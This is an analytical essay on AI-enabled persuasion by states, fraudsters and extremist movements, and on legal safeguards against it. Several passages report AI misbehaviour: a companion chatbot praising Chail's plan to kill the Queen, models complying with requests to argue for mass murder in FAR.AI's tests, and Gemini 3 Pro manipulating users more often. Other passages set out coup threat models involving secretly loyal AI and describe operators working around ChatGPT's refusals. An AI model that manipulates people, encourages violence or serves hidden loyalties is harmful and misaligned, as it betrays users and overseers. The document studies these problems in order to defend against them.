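A government could avoid force by offering a prisoner earlier release if he accepts treatment. One precedent is a 1996 California law that makes parole for some people who have repeatedly committed sexual offences against children conditional on taking a drug that reduces sexual desire.

The case for such offers is that they give a prisoner an extra choice. If he would rather take a drug than spend six more years in a cell, a ban on the offer keeps him there for the sake of his freedom. This reasoning works only if refusing leaves him no worse off than before. Imagine a parole board that releases 30 of 100 eligible prisoners each year, so that each has a 30% chance. The prison then introduces a treatment programme, and the board becomes twice as likely to release those who join. If 90 join and the board still releases 30 people, a refuser's chance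 *x* is given by

$$90 \times 2x + 10x = 30, \quad x \approx 0.16$$

The chance of release rises only from 30% to 32% for those who join, but falls to 16% for those who refuse. As with the firm's 10% bonus, an offer that nearly everyone accepts works mostly as a penalty for refusing.

Prisoners should be able to get treatment for addiction or violent impulses whenever they want it, and the parole board should judge their behaviour without learning who was treated. Prisoners whose treatment works would still have a better chance of parole, because they would behave better. But some prisoners are safe to release only while they take a drug, and a board that cannot make the drug a condition will keep them in prison. A court could allow an exception for a reversible treatment aimed narrowly at the behaviour behind the crime, but it should never allow one for a permanent change or for a change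 in someone's politics or religion.

### State influence operations in 2025 and 2026

Governments already use AI to try to influence people, but there is much more public evidence of their efforts than of their success. The most detailed account comes from a ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement, whom OpenAI banned. He had asked the model to edit progress reports on "cyber special operations" against critics of the Communist Party in China and abroad. The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and more than 100 tactics.

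| Operation | What the operators attempted | Evidence of effect |
|---|---|---|
| Against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister | Hostile memes and hashtags from fake accounts | No more than four views for any of the YouTube videos found; 108 for the most-viewed meme on the art site Pixiv |
| Against Chinese dissidents abroad | A false obituary, a website exposing personal details, thousands of false complaints to X | X restricted one target's account, but the cause is unconfirmed |
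| Rybar, a Russian network | Batches of AI-written comments; proposals for election interference in Africa | Tens of thousands of views for some posts and almost none for others; no sign of the African work on the ground |

View counts measure reach, not persuasion, and the progress reports may be exaggerated, since their author was probably writing for superiors. OpenAI found that an account's popularity mattered more than whether AI had written its messages. Its earlier threat report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), describes covert influence attempts possibly linked to Russia and Iran. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two more groups of accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned in connection with attempts to influence American debates about AI.

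In 2023 the US Department of Justice accused Chinese police officers of using fake accounts to harass and threaten dissidents abroad. Much of this activity aims to silence critics rather than to persuade anyone. The Chinese tactics included pressuring dissidents' families and targeting dissidents' mental health, which is closer to coercion than to propaganda. This could work even if nobody believed the memes, because a frightened critic stops talking and other citizens hear less of one side.

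Company reports are also incomplete. OpenAI sees only what people do with its own models, and the Chinese operators also ran other models on their own computers. When ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign against Takaichi in mid-October 2025, the operators went ahead without it, and by the end of the month the user asked it for help with a progress report. OpenAI also sells its models to the US government, so the absence of American agencies from these cases is weak evidence that they do nothing similar.

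### If only the government has the most persuasive AI

These operations used models that their targets could use too. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, considers what could happen if a few officials or company executives had sole access to AI systems better than any human at persuasion, strategy, weapons design and hacking. Today even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Forethought worries most that leaders could replace these people with AI systems loyal only to the leaders. Persuasive AI could also remove this check by changing what these people want.

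A leader with such a system wouldn't need to persuade the whole country. A few hundred generals, judges, legislators and editors might be enough, and officials could plausibly require them to use a government AI assistant at work. The danger is greatest where one person decides. Suppose the AI has a 20% chance of talking any given official into approving an abuse. If approval needs a majority of a nine-member panel, and the AI's chances with each member are independent, the probability is

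$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.2^k\,0.8^{9-k} \approx 0.02$$

or 2%. That is a tenth of the risk with a single decision-maker, such as the CIA director who approves human research. In practice the chances would not be independent, because persuaded members would work on the others, so some of the panel should come from institutions that do not use the system.

Forethought recommends that developers share advanced capabilities with several independent groups, audit models for secret loyalties, and protect the models even from the company's senior executives. It also recommends rules that stop government AI from serving a party's interests. It acknowledges that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, but argues that some are beyond any one person's control and that a leader without a clear opportunity may never try to seize power.

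Sharing access to highly persuasive AI conflicts with limits on extreme persuasion, because each additional group with access could misuse it. A reasonable compromise is to give courts, legislative auditors and opposition parties' technical staff supervised access to test the government's system and build defences, but not to persuade the public.

### Safeguards for state power

The first safeguard is an absolute ban on public bodies trying to change what people want without their consent, by any method that those people do not know about or cannot refuse. The ban should cover operations as well as research, and foreigners as well as citizens, with no exception for emergencies or classified work. Absolute rules have drawbacks, and officials will imagine a terrorist whom a drug might turn into an informer. But an exception for serious threats would have let MKUltra's managers continue, because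 they justified each step by what the enemy might be doing. A separate law would cover court-approved treatment of a serious illness, and judges would have to watch the boundary between treatment and banned methods closely.

Government persuasion would stay legal if the government disclosed it. A public register could list each campaign's sponsor, aim, audience, cost and any instructions given to an AI, and each conversation should begin by stating the sponsor and aim. Congress already bars American agencies from spending money on unauthorised propaganda, and its auditors have applied this ban to news segments that hid their government source. In the experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, disclosing a chatbot's instructions roughly halved its effect, so honest campaigns would lose some of their power. Governments can make up for that with better evidence, and disclosure would give citizens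 a way to notice dishonest campaigns.

Auditors should answer to the legislature, with a guaranteed role for the opposition, and be able to read the AI systems' instructions and logs without notice. They should also examine spending records, since most of the surviving papers from MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control research program, were financial. An outside archive should receive a copy of the logs as the system creates them, so that a departing director can't destroy the only record.

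Buying from several suppliers makes it harder for one company to hide a loyalty in every government system, and it lets auditors compare the systems' answers. It does not restrain a government that intends to abuse the systems, because if one supplier refuses a request, officials can take it to another. Every contract should therefore forbid the same uses, and suppliers should have to report the requests they refuse to the auditors.

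Courts need the power to order disclosure, since people cannot sue over an influence they never noticed. A judge should be able to inspect secret files privately, and to accept a case from someone who can show only that they belong to a group the government probably targeted. If the judge finds a breach, the agency should have to tell the victims. Such powers would have helped the people the CIA drugged, but they would not help someone in Xinjiang, where judges answer to the ruling party. In countries like that, the remaining restraints come from outside, such as companies that refuse to supply the technology and researchers who publish leaked records.

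### Public health campaigns and schools

Critics may say that the ban would outlaw ordinary things governments do. Anti-smoking campaigns try to make people want to quit, and schools try to make children care about honesty, fairness and often their country. If an AI could talk parents into vaccinating their children, a ban that prevented this would lead to deaths.

Most health campaigns would still be allowed, because people know about them and can ignore them. A health ministry could offer a chatbot that answers parents' questions about vaccines and openly argues for vaccination. It could not use a chatbot that posed as a worried mother in a parents' group, even if this persuaded more people. Some children would probably catch diseases because of this restriction. But people could trust that the other parents in the group were real, and a later government could not use the same method for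 its own ends.

Programmes against extremism are a harder case. A government has good reason to try to talk someone out of planning an attack, but ODIHR lists measures to prevent violent extremism among the ways states have interfered with freedom of thought. It would be acceptable to offer an openly identified counsellor whom the person can refuse, but not to force people into sessions when they have only expressed an opinion.

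Schools need their own rules because attendance is compulsory and young children cannot give informed consent, so a right to refuse would not protect them. ODIHR notes that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, requires states to respect parents' freedom to choose their children's religious and moral education. In 1976, the European Court of Human Rights allowed Denmark to continue compulsory sex education. It held that schools may teach subjects that parents object to if they do so objectively, critically and with room for different views, but may not indoctrinate.

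That standard works for a textbook because parents can read it and every pupil gets the same one. But an AI tutor could teach patriotism differently to each child, learning over ten years which stories move her and which doubts to answer first. A school could let the tutor adapt how it teaches fractions but require it to teach contested values from a published text, in a class where pupils can disagree with one another. Parents and auditors could also use test accounts to compare what the tutor tells children from different backgrounds. Even with these safeguards, an eighteen-year-old who grew up with the tutor may find it hard to tell which of her loyalties she would have formed without it.

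## Protecting people from fraudsters, abusers and radical movements

Fraudsters, abusive partners and violent movements work in private messages, often under false names. This makes their use of AI harder to audit than a school's AI tutor, which auditors can test because they know where it is and who runs it. These groups start with no legal power over their targets, so they have to gain control step by step.

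### From first contact to obedience

Romance fraud and extremist recruitment follow much the same course. The fraudster or recruiter looks for someone who is lonely, grieving or angry, wins their trust, draws them away from people who might object, and then asks for more and more. In the scam compounds that Gressel and colleagues investigated, workers had to learn a target's job, family background, daily schedule and investment experience within the first few conversations. Their team then dropped targets who had little money, replied rarely or kept expressing doubts.

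| Step | Romance fraud | Extremist recruitment | What AI could make cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a vulnerable person | Mass messages, dating profiles | Open forums, games, video comments | Writing thousands of different openings and sorting the replies |
| Winning trust | Weeks of daily affection | Company, and someone to blame for a grievance | Attentive replies in any language |
| Isolating | A move to an encrypted app | A closed group that despises outsiders | An answer to every doubt a relative raises, at any hour |
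| Raising commitment | A small investment, then savings and loans | Sharing a post, then doing a task, then violence | Keeping up the pressure between requests |

The evidence is best for the first two steps. From late 2024, Gressel and colleagues asked 34 insiders about AI. All of them said workers used ChatGPT every day, mainly to polish messages, translate them and draft replies. Face-swapping for short video calls was also routine. But none of them described a scam that AI ran from start to finish. They said that trafficked workers still cost less than the software, and that managers did not trust AI with the final step, taking the money. The price of AI is falling, so cost may not hold automation back for long.

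There is less evidence that AI recruits extremists. The International Centre for Counter-Terrorism (ICCT), a research centre in The Hague, has identified at least eleven plots involving generative AI in Europe and North America since the start of 2025. ICCT's *“Tell me how to make a bomb”: Terrorist use of conversational AI* concentrates on how plotters used it to prepare attacks, so it doesn't show what drew them to the cause. *In Their Eyes* (Lecerf, Vlagyimirova and colleagues, 2026) reviews 41 official reports from 23 EU countries and finds that the terrorist threat is broadly stable, though parts of the far-right online scene help with recruitment.

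The people involved are getting younger. Almost a third of terrorism suspects in the EU in 2024 were under 20, according to EconoTimes' *EU Reports Find Younger Terror Suspects, Unprecedented AI Propaganda Use*. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Sve više maloljetnika među teroristima, upozorio EUROPOL* reports that attacks fell in 2025 while security services warned that more minors were turning to terrorism.

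A chatbot can also encourage violence when no movement is involved. In 2021, Jaswant Singh Chail broke into the grounds of Windsor Castle with a crossbow, intending to kill the Queen. He had exchanged more than 5,000 messages with a companion chatbot. The chatbot didn't give him the idea, but it praised his plan, whereas a friend might have called a doctor. In 2023, a British judge accepted that he had been psychotic and sentenced him to nine years.

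### What the fraud figures can tell us

Police have much better figures for romance fraud. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 23,159 complaints about romance and similar confidence scams, with losses of $929 million. People aged 60 or over made 44% of these complaints and lost 63% of the money. In Britain, Report Fraud's *Romance fraud costs UK victims £102 million as cases rise sharply* lists 10,784 reports for 2025, up 29% in a year, with an average loss of £9,500. Police think part of the rise may be because victims are more willing to report.

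Romance scam reports from the youngest adult customers of the British bank Lloyds rose by 59%, according to Scott's *Romance Scam Reports Surge 24% At Lloyds* (2026). But people over 65 still lost 55% of the money, SmarterArticles reports in *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026).

Few of these reports mention AI. American victims linked it to 626 of the romance complaints and $19 million of the losses, about 2%. Across all types of fraud in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, reports that mention AI rose from 193 to 956 in a year, and the losses in those reports rose from £1.2 million to £9.6 million, according to Report Fraud's *City of London Police intelligence assessment highlights emerging fraud trends* (2026).

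These numbers mostly measure what victims notice. If every insider in a sample of 34 says colleagues use ChatGPT daily, the true share is probably far above 2%. The FBI says many victims of investment scams do not realise how far AI was involved. The British increase is also hard to interpret, because people who have read about cloned voices are more likely to suspect one. A designer should therefore use police figures to decide whom to protect, and interviews and seized equipment to learn what criminals are using.

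### Whether leading models will argue for harmful causes

FAR.AI, a non-profit AI safety organisation, tested which AI models an extremist could use as a recruiter. Its study, *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2025), used 600 statements in six groups of 100. They included harmless opinions, conspiracy theories and, in the worst group, calls for acts such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking.

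The researchers told each model to persuade a user who disagreed with the statement. Another model played the user, with a starting belief in the statement of at most 20 out of 100, so no person had to be the target of the arguments. A third model then judged whether each reply tried to persuade, and a further check identified refusals. Three researchers labelled a sample of replies by hand, and the judging model's labels matched the majority label 84% of the time.

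The results for the worst group varied widely, even within one company.

| Company | Models in the 2025 test | Models in the February 2026 retest |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o tried on 59 of 100 topics; o3 and o4-mini nearly always refused | GPT-5.1: near zero |
| Anthropic | Claude 4 Opus tried on about 30%; Claude 4 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku nearly always refused | Claude Opus 4.5: near zero |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro tried on about 30%; Gemini 2.0 Flash on most | Gemini 3 Pro: about 25% or 90%, depending on its settings; Gemini 3 Flash: much lower than Pro's main result |
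| Meta | Llama 3.1 8B nearly always refused | Not included |

When the researchers asked GPT-4o to help with the harmful acts themselves, it refused all 100 times. Its safety training evidently covered helping with a crime much better than persuading someone else to commit one.

The team sent its findings to Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. *Frontier LLMs Attempt to Persuade into Harmful Topics* (2025), FAR.AI's summary, reports that a later release of Gemini 2.5 agreed to argue for extreme causes less often than earlier releases, by more than 50 percentage points. But in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (2026), the same team found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost every request in the main test. The results for GPT and Claude show that a company can get the rate close to zero, but it can rise again with the next release, as it did for Google. All three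 companies have since released newer models, so a regulator would need to repeat the test on each one.

Google's safety report found that Gemini 3 Pro was more likely than its predecessors to try to manipulate people, but found no evidence that it was more effective at doing so. Kowal and colleagues reply that the average odds of changing someone's belief had roughly doubled, and that the trial was too small to show whether this was due to chance. Researchers cannot ethically test terrorist recruitment on real people. *From Discovery to Deployment* describes the nearest substitute, a study of nearly 3,000 people in which GPT-4o was as effective at raising belief in conspiracy theories as at lowering it.

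Refusals also offer no protection when criminals run their own model. Begmuratov repeated part of the test in early 2026 with four open-weight models, which produced arguments for conspiracy theories in 85–100% of cases. More fundamentally, the test starts with the harmful cause, whereas a recruiter starts by making friends. A recruiter could still use a model that refuses to praise a massacre to comfort a lonely teenager for six weeks, because none of those messages would mention violence.

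### Undue influence

Courts have judged claims of control over another person's mind for centuries, mostly in disputes about property. In English law, a court can cancel a contract or gift that someone obtained through undue influence. The claimant can prove improper pressure directly, or she can show that she placed trust and confidence in the other side and that ordinary motives do not easily explain the transaction. The other side must then prove that she acted freely, often by showing that she had independent advice. This lets the court draw an inference from the relationship and the transaction, so it does not have to examine her state of mind directly.

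In *Allcard v Skinner* (1887), a woman had joined an Anglican sisterhood whose rules forbade members to seek outside advice without permission, and had given it about £7,000. The Court of Appeal held that she could have recovered what remained of her gifts because of the sisterhood's influence over her, even though the head of the order had acted sincerely. She lost because she waited about six years after leaving to sue. People who take years to see their past devotion differently could lose their claims in the same way.

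Wills are harder to challenge. The person who could best describe the pressure is dead, and the challenger must prove that the pressure overpowered that person's wishes, because the law allows strong persuasion. In 2025 the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, recommended letting courts infer undue influence in a will from suspicious circumstances.

Suppose a companion app persuades a widower to give his house to the company that runs it. A court would have to treat his trust in the character as trust in the company, which seems a small step because the company controls the character's instructions and gets the house. The law would help Grant less, because his problem is finding the fraudster rather than proving that the deal was unfair. It also covers only transactions, so it would not help a man who has given up his friends but has not lost any money.

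### Coercive control

Section 76 of the Serious Crime Act 2015 made controlling or coercive behaviour a crime in England and Wales, with a maximum sentence of five years. The behaviour must be repeated or continuous and have a serious effect on the victim. The effect is serious if the victim feared violence on at least two occasions, or suffered serious alarm or distress that substantially disrupted daily life. Prosecutors must also show that the offender knew or ought to have known that the behaviour would have this effect. Messages, bank records and testimony from friends who stopped seeing the victim can establish the pattern.

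A man who sets an AI to read his partner's messages, criticise her friends and demand to know where she is would be as responsible as if he had done it all himself. The program's logs might make the case easier to prove. But the offence applies only to people who are "personally connected", which means partners, former partners and relatives. Since 2023 they no longer have to live together. The offence does not normally cover a cult leader, a recruiter or an employer, and it is uncertain whether a fraudster's invented romance would count as an intimate relationship.

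Extending the offence to any relationship would close this gap, but the law would still require the victim to feel fear or distress. A convert who has learned to love the group may feel neither, and Grant was not distressed until his money had gone.

### France's law on psychological subjection

France comes closest to punishing control over a mind as such. The About-Picard law of 2001, aimed at abusive sects, made it a crime to abuse someone's ignorance or weakness. It protects minors, people who are vulnerable through age, illness or disability, and people in a state of "psychological or physical subjection". That state must result from serious or repeated pressure, or from techniques capable of altering judgment. The abuse must lead the victim to do, or fail to do, something that seriously harms them.

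Thierry Tilly's case shows how psychological manipulation can be proved in court. Over several years, partly by telephone, he convinced eleven members of an aristocratic family that conspirators were plotting against them. They shut themselves away in their château, broke with friends and lost about €4.5 million. A Bordeaux court sentenced Tilly to eight years in prison in 2012, and an appeal court raised this to ten. The judges could compare the family's earlier lives with what followed, trace the money and hear from relatives who had got out. An AI could hold similar telephone conversations with many families at once.

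In May 2024, France added a separate offence of placing or keeping someone in psychological subjection. Prosecutors no longer have to show that the offender exploited the subjection for a further purpose if they can prove that it seriously damaged the person's physical or mental health. The maximum sentence rises from three years to five if the offender acts through an online service or a digital medium, so the law could clearly apply to someone who uses an AI system to subject another person. A company whose companion app unintentionally made users dependent would be harder to convict.

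### The dispute over brainwashing

The phrase "techniques capable of altering judgment" is less precise than it sounds, and researchers have argued about such techniques since the 1950s. The journalist Edward Hunter popularised the word "brainwashing" in 1950 to describe Communist methods in China. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton then interviewed 40 people in Hong Kong who had been through Chinese "thought reform", many of them in prison. His 1961 book described captors who controlled what people heard, extracted confessions and divided the world into the pure and the impure. Few of the Westerners he met stayed converted for long after their release.

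In the 1970s and 1980s, the psychologist Margaret Singer and others applied these ideas to new religious movements, whose recruits were not usually prisoners. The sociologist Eileen Barker found that of about 1,000 people who attended introductory workshops of the Unification Church (the "Moonies") in the London area in 1979, roughly 90% did not join. No more than 5% were full-time members two years later. In 1987 the American Psychological Association declined to endorse a report by a task force that Singer led, because the report lacked scientific rigour.

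Barker's figures are strong evidence against an irresistible technique, but we learn less from them about the few who stayed. The sociologist Benjamin Zablocki argued that researchers should look at how hard it is to leave rather than how easily people join. A group may recruit members by ordinary means and then make leaving feel impossible once they have no savings, no outside friends and a great fear of damnation.

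Likewise, anyone who claims that a chatbot can brainwash people should have to report how many users it failed to influence and how many later drifted away. For now, the default assumption should be that most will drift away. But low retention matters less when recruiting is easy. If AI lets each recruiter talk to ten times as many people, and the share who stay falls by half, the movement still ends up with five times as many lasting members. An AI could also keep talking to members at home after a disappointing meeting, which is when many people used to leave. Nobody has measured whether this would keep them in the movement, and a study would have to track them for years.

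### The religious-freedom objection

Critics of laws like France's fear that officials will use them against unpopular faiths. A hostile prosecutor could call a monk's life subjection because he gives away his property, sees little of his family and obeys a superior. The history of the idea of "brainwashing" supports the critics. In the 1970s, some American parents hired "deprogrammers" to abduct their adult children from religious groups and argue with them in locked rooms until they recanted.

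In *Jehovah's Witnesses of Moscow v. Russia* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights reviewed Russian courts' decision to dissolve the community, partly for using "mind control". The Court observed that the term has no generally accepted scientific definition, and that the Russian courts had not named anyone whose freedom of conscience the group had violated.

A legislature can meet most of the objection by regulating conduct rather than doctrine. In *Molko v. Holy Spirit Association* (1988), the California Supreme Court let two former Unification Church members sue for fraud because recruiters had hidden their affiliation with the church. The judges did not have to decide whether the church's teachings were true. A law on AI recruitment could avoid that question too, by requiring a chatbot to name the movement behind it at first contact and forbidding threats against people who leave.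 The law should apply equally to churches, political parties, coaching firms and companion apps, and prosecutors should have to identify a victim to bring a criminal case.

Such a law would not cover some harmful groups. Ammann's jazz cult, for example, might tell newcomers its name and describe its methods, yet still gradually weaken their ability to leave. The French offence could apply to the cult if the damage is serious, which is a reason to keep that threshold high rather than abolish the offence.

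### Safeguards and the evidence for them

Since October 2024, British banks have been able to delay a payment for up to 72 extra hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. They must also refund many victims of bank-transfer fraud, up to £85,000, which gives them a financial reason to check. The FBI's recovery team froze about two-thirds of the money it pursued in 2024, which suggests that speed matters. But the team depends on quick reports, and people in love with a fraudster rarely make them. A three-day wait would have changed little for Jean Booth, who paid Donnie for months.

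Warnings from investigators have better support. In Operation Level Up, the FBI identifies people who are still paying into cryptocurrency scams and contacts them. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* reports that the operation has reached more than 8,000 victims since 2024 and cut losses by over $500 million, or about $62,500 per victim. The savings figure is the FBI's estimate of what victims would otherwise have lost, made without a comparison group, but even a tenth of it would probably justify the calls. These warnings come from someone who already has evidence about the particular scam, unlike the warnings about tactics that software can display during a chat.

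Identity checks make it more expensive for fraudsters to find victims. Gressel and colleagues found that scammers set up profiles using identities bought for $70–100 each, which is little compared with an average British loss of £9,500. If dating sites closed suspicious accounts so quickly that a fraudster needed 50 accounts for each victim, the identities alone would cost up to $5,000. No trial has shown how much this would reduce fraud, and a brief video call is a weak check when face-swapping is routine.

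SmarterArticles describes an economic model by Xieyu Yin and Fenghua Wen in which trust attracts fraud when it delays verification. Sites should therefore verify users' identities before letting them send messages, because after three months of affection, a victim may feel that asking for proof is insulting. These checks would endanger some people who need to hide, including those escaping an abusive partner, so they suit dating and investment services better than the whole internet.

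AI providers can look for patterns that no single message reveals, such as one account writing affectionate messages to thirty people in six languages. OpenAI's bans on scam networks show that this monitoring catches some of them, but not what share, and the insiders' daily use of ChatGPT suggests that it misses many. Monitoring also means that a company examines private conversations, which a government might later want to read for other reasons. Providers should limit monitoring to signs of organised deception, have a person review each case, and publish how many accounts they wrongly closed.

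There is encouraging but weak evidence that support helps people leave radical movements and recover from fraud. EXIT-Deutschland, which has helped people leave Germany's far right since 2000, says that only about 3% of more than 500 participants went back. But they had already decided to leave when they asked for help, so many might have succeeded without it. In Britain, more than 10,600 fraud victims received specialist care in the first half of 2026. According to Report Fraud, nearly three-quarters of the victims surveyed said the support and advice made them feel safer, but this doesn't show that they were less likely to be defrauded again.

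Victims without such help are easy targets for further scams. *Scams in the US are at a record high* (Mendoza, Linderman and Kinetz, 2026) describes a widower who lost $800,000 in a scam involving a fictitious woman. He reported it to the police and the FBI, without result. Another scammer then offered to recover the money for a fee. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about "recovery scams" in 2025.

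Exit support should be voluntary, because forcing it on someone is deprogramming. It also has to offer something to replace what the person is giving up. A former extremist may need a job and new friends more than a debate about ideology. Booth was counting on a home with Donnie, so help with housing might have done more than another warning about his photographs.
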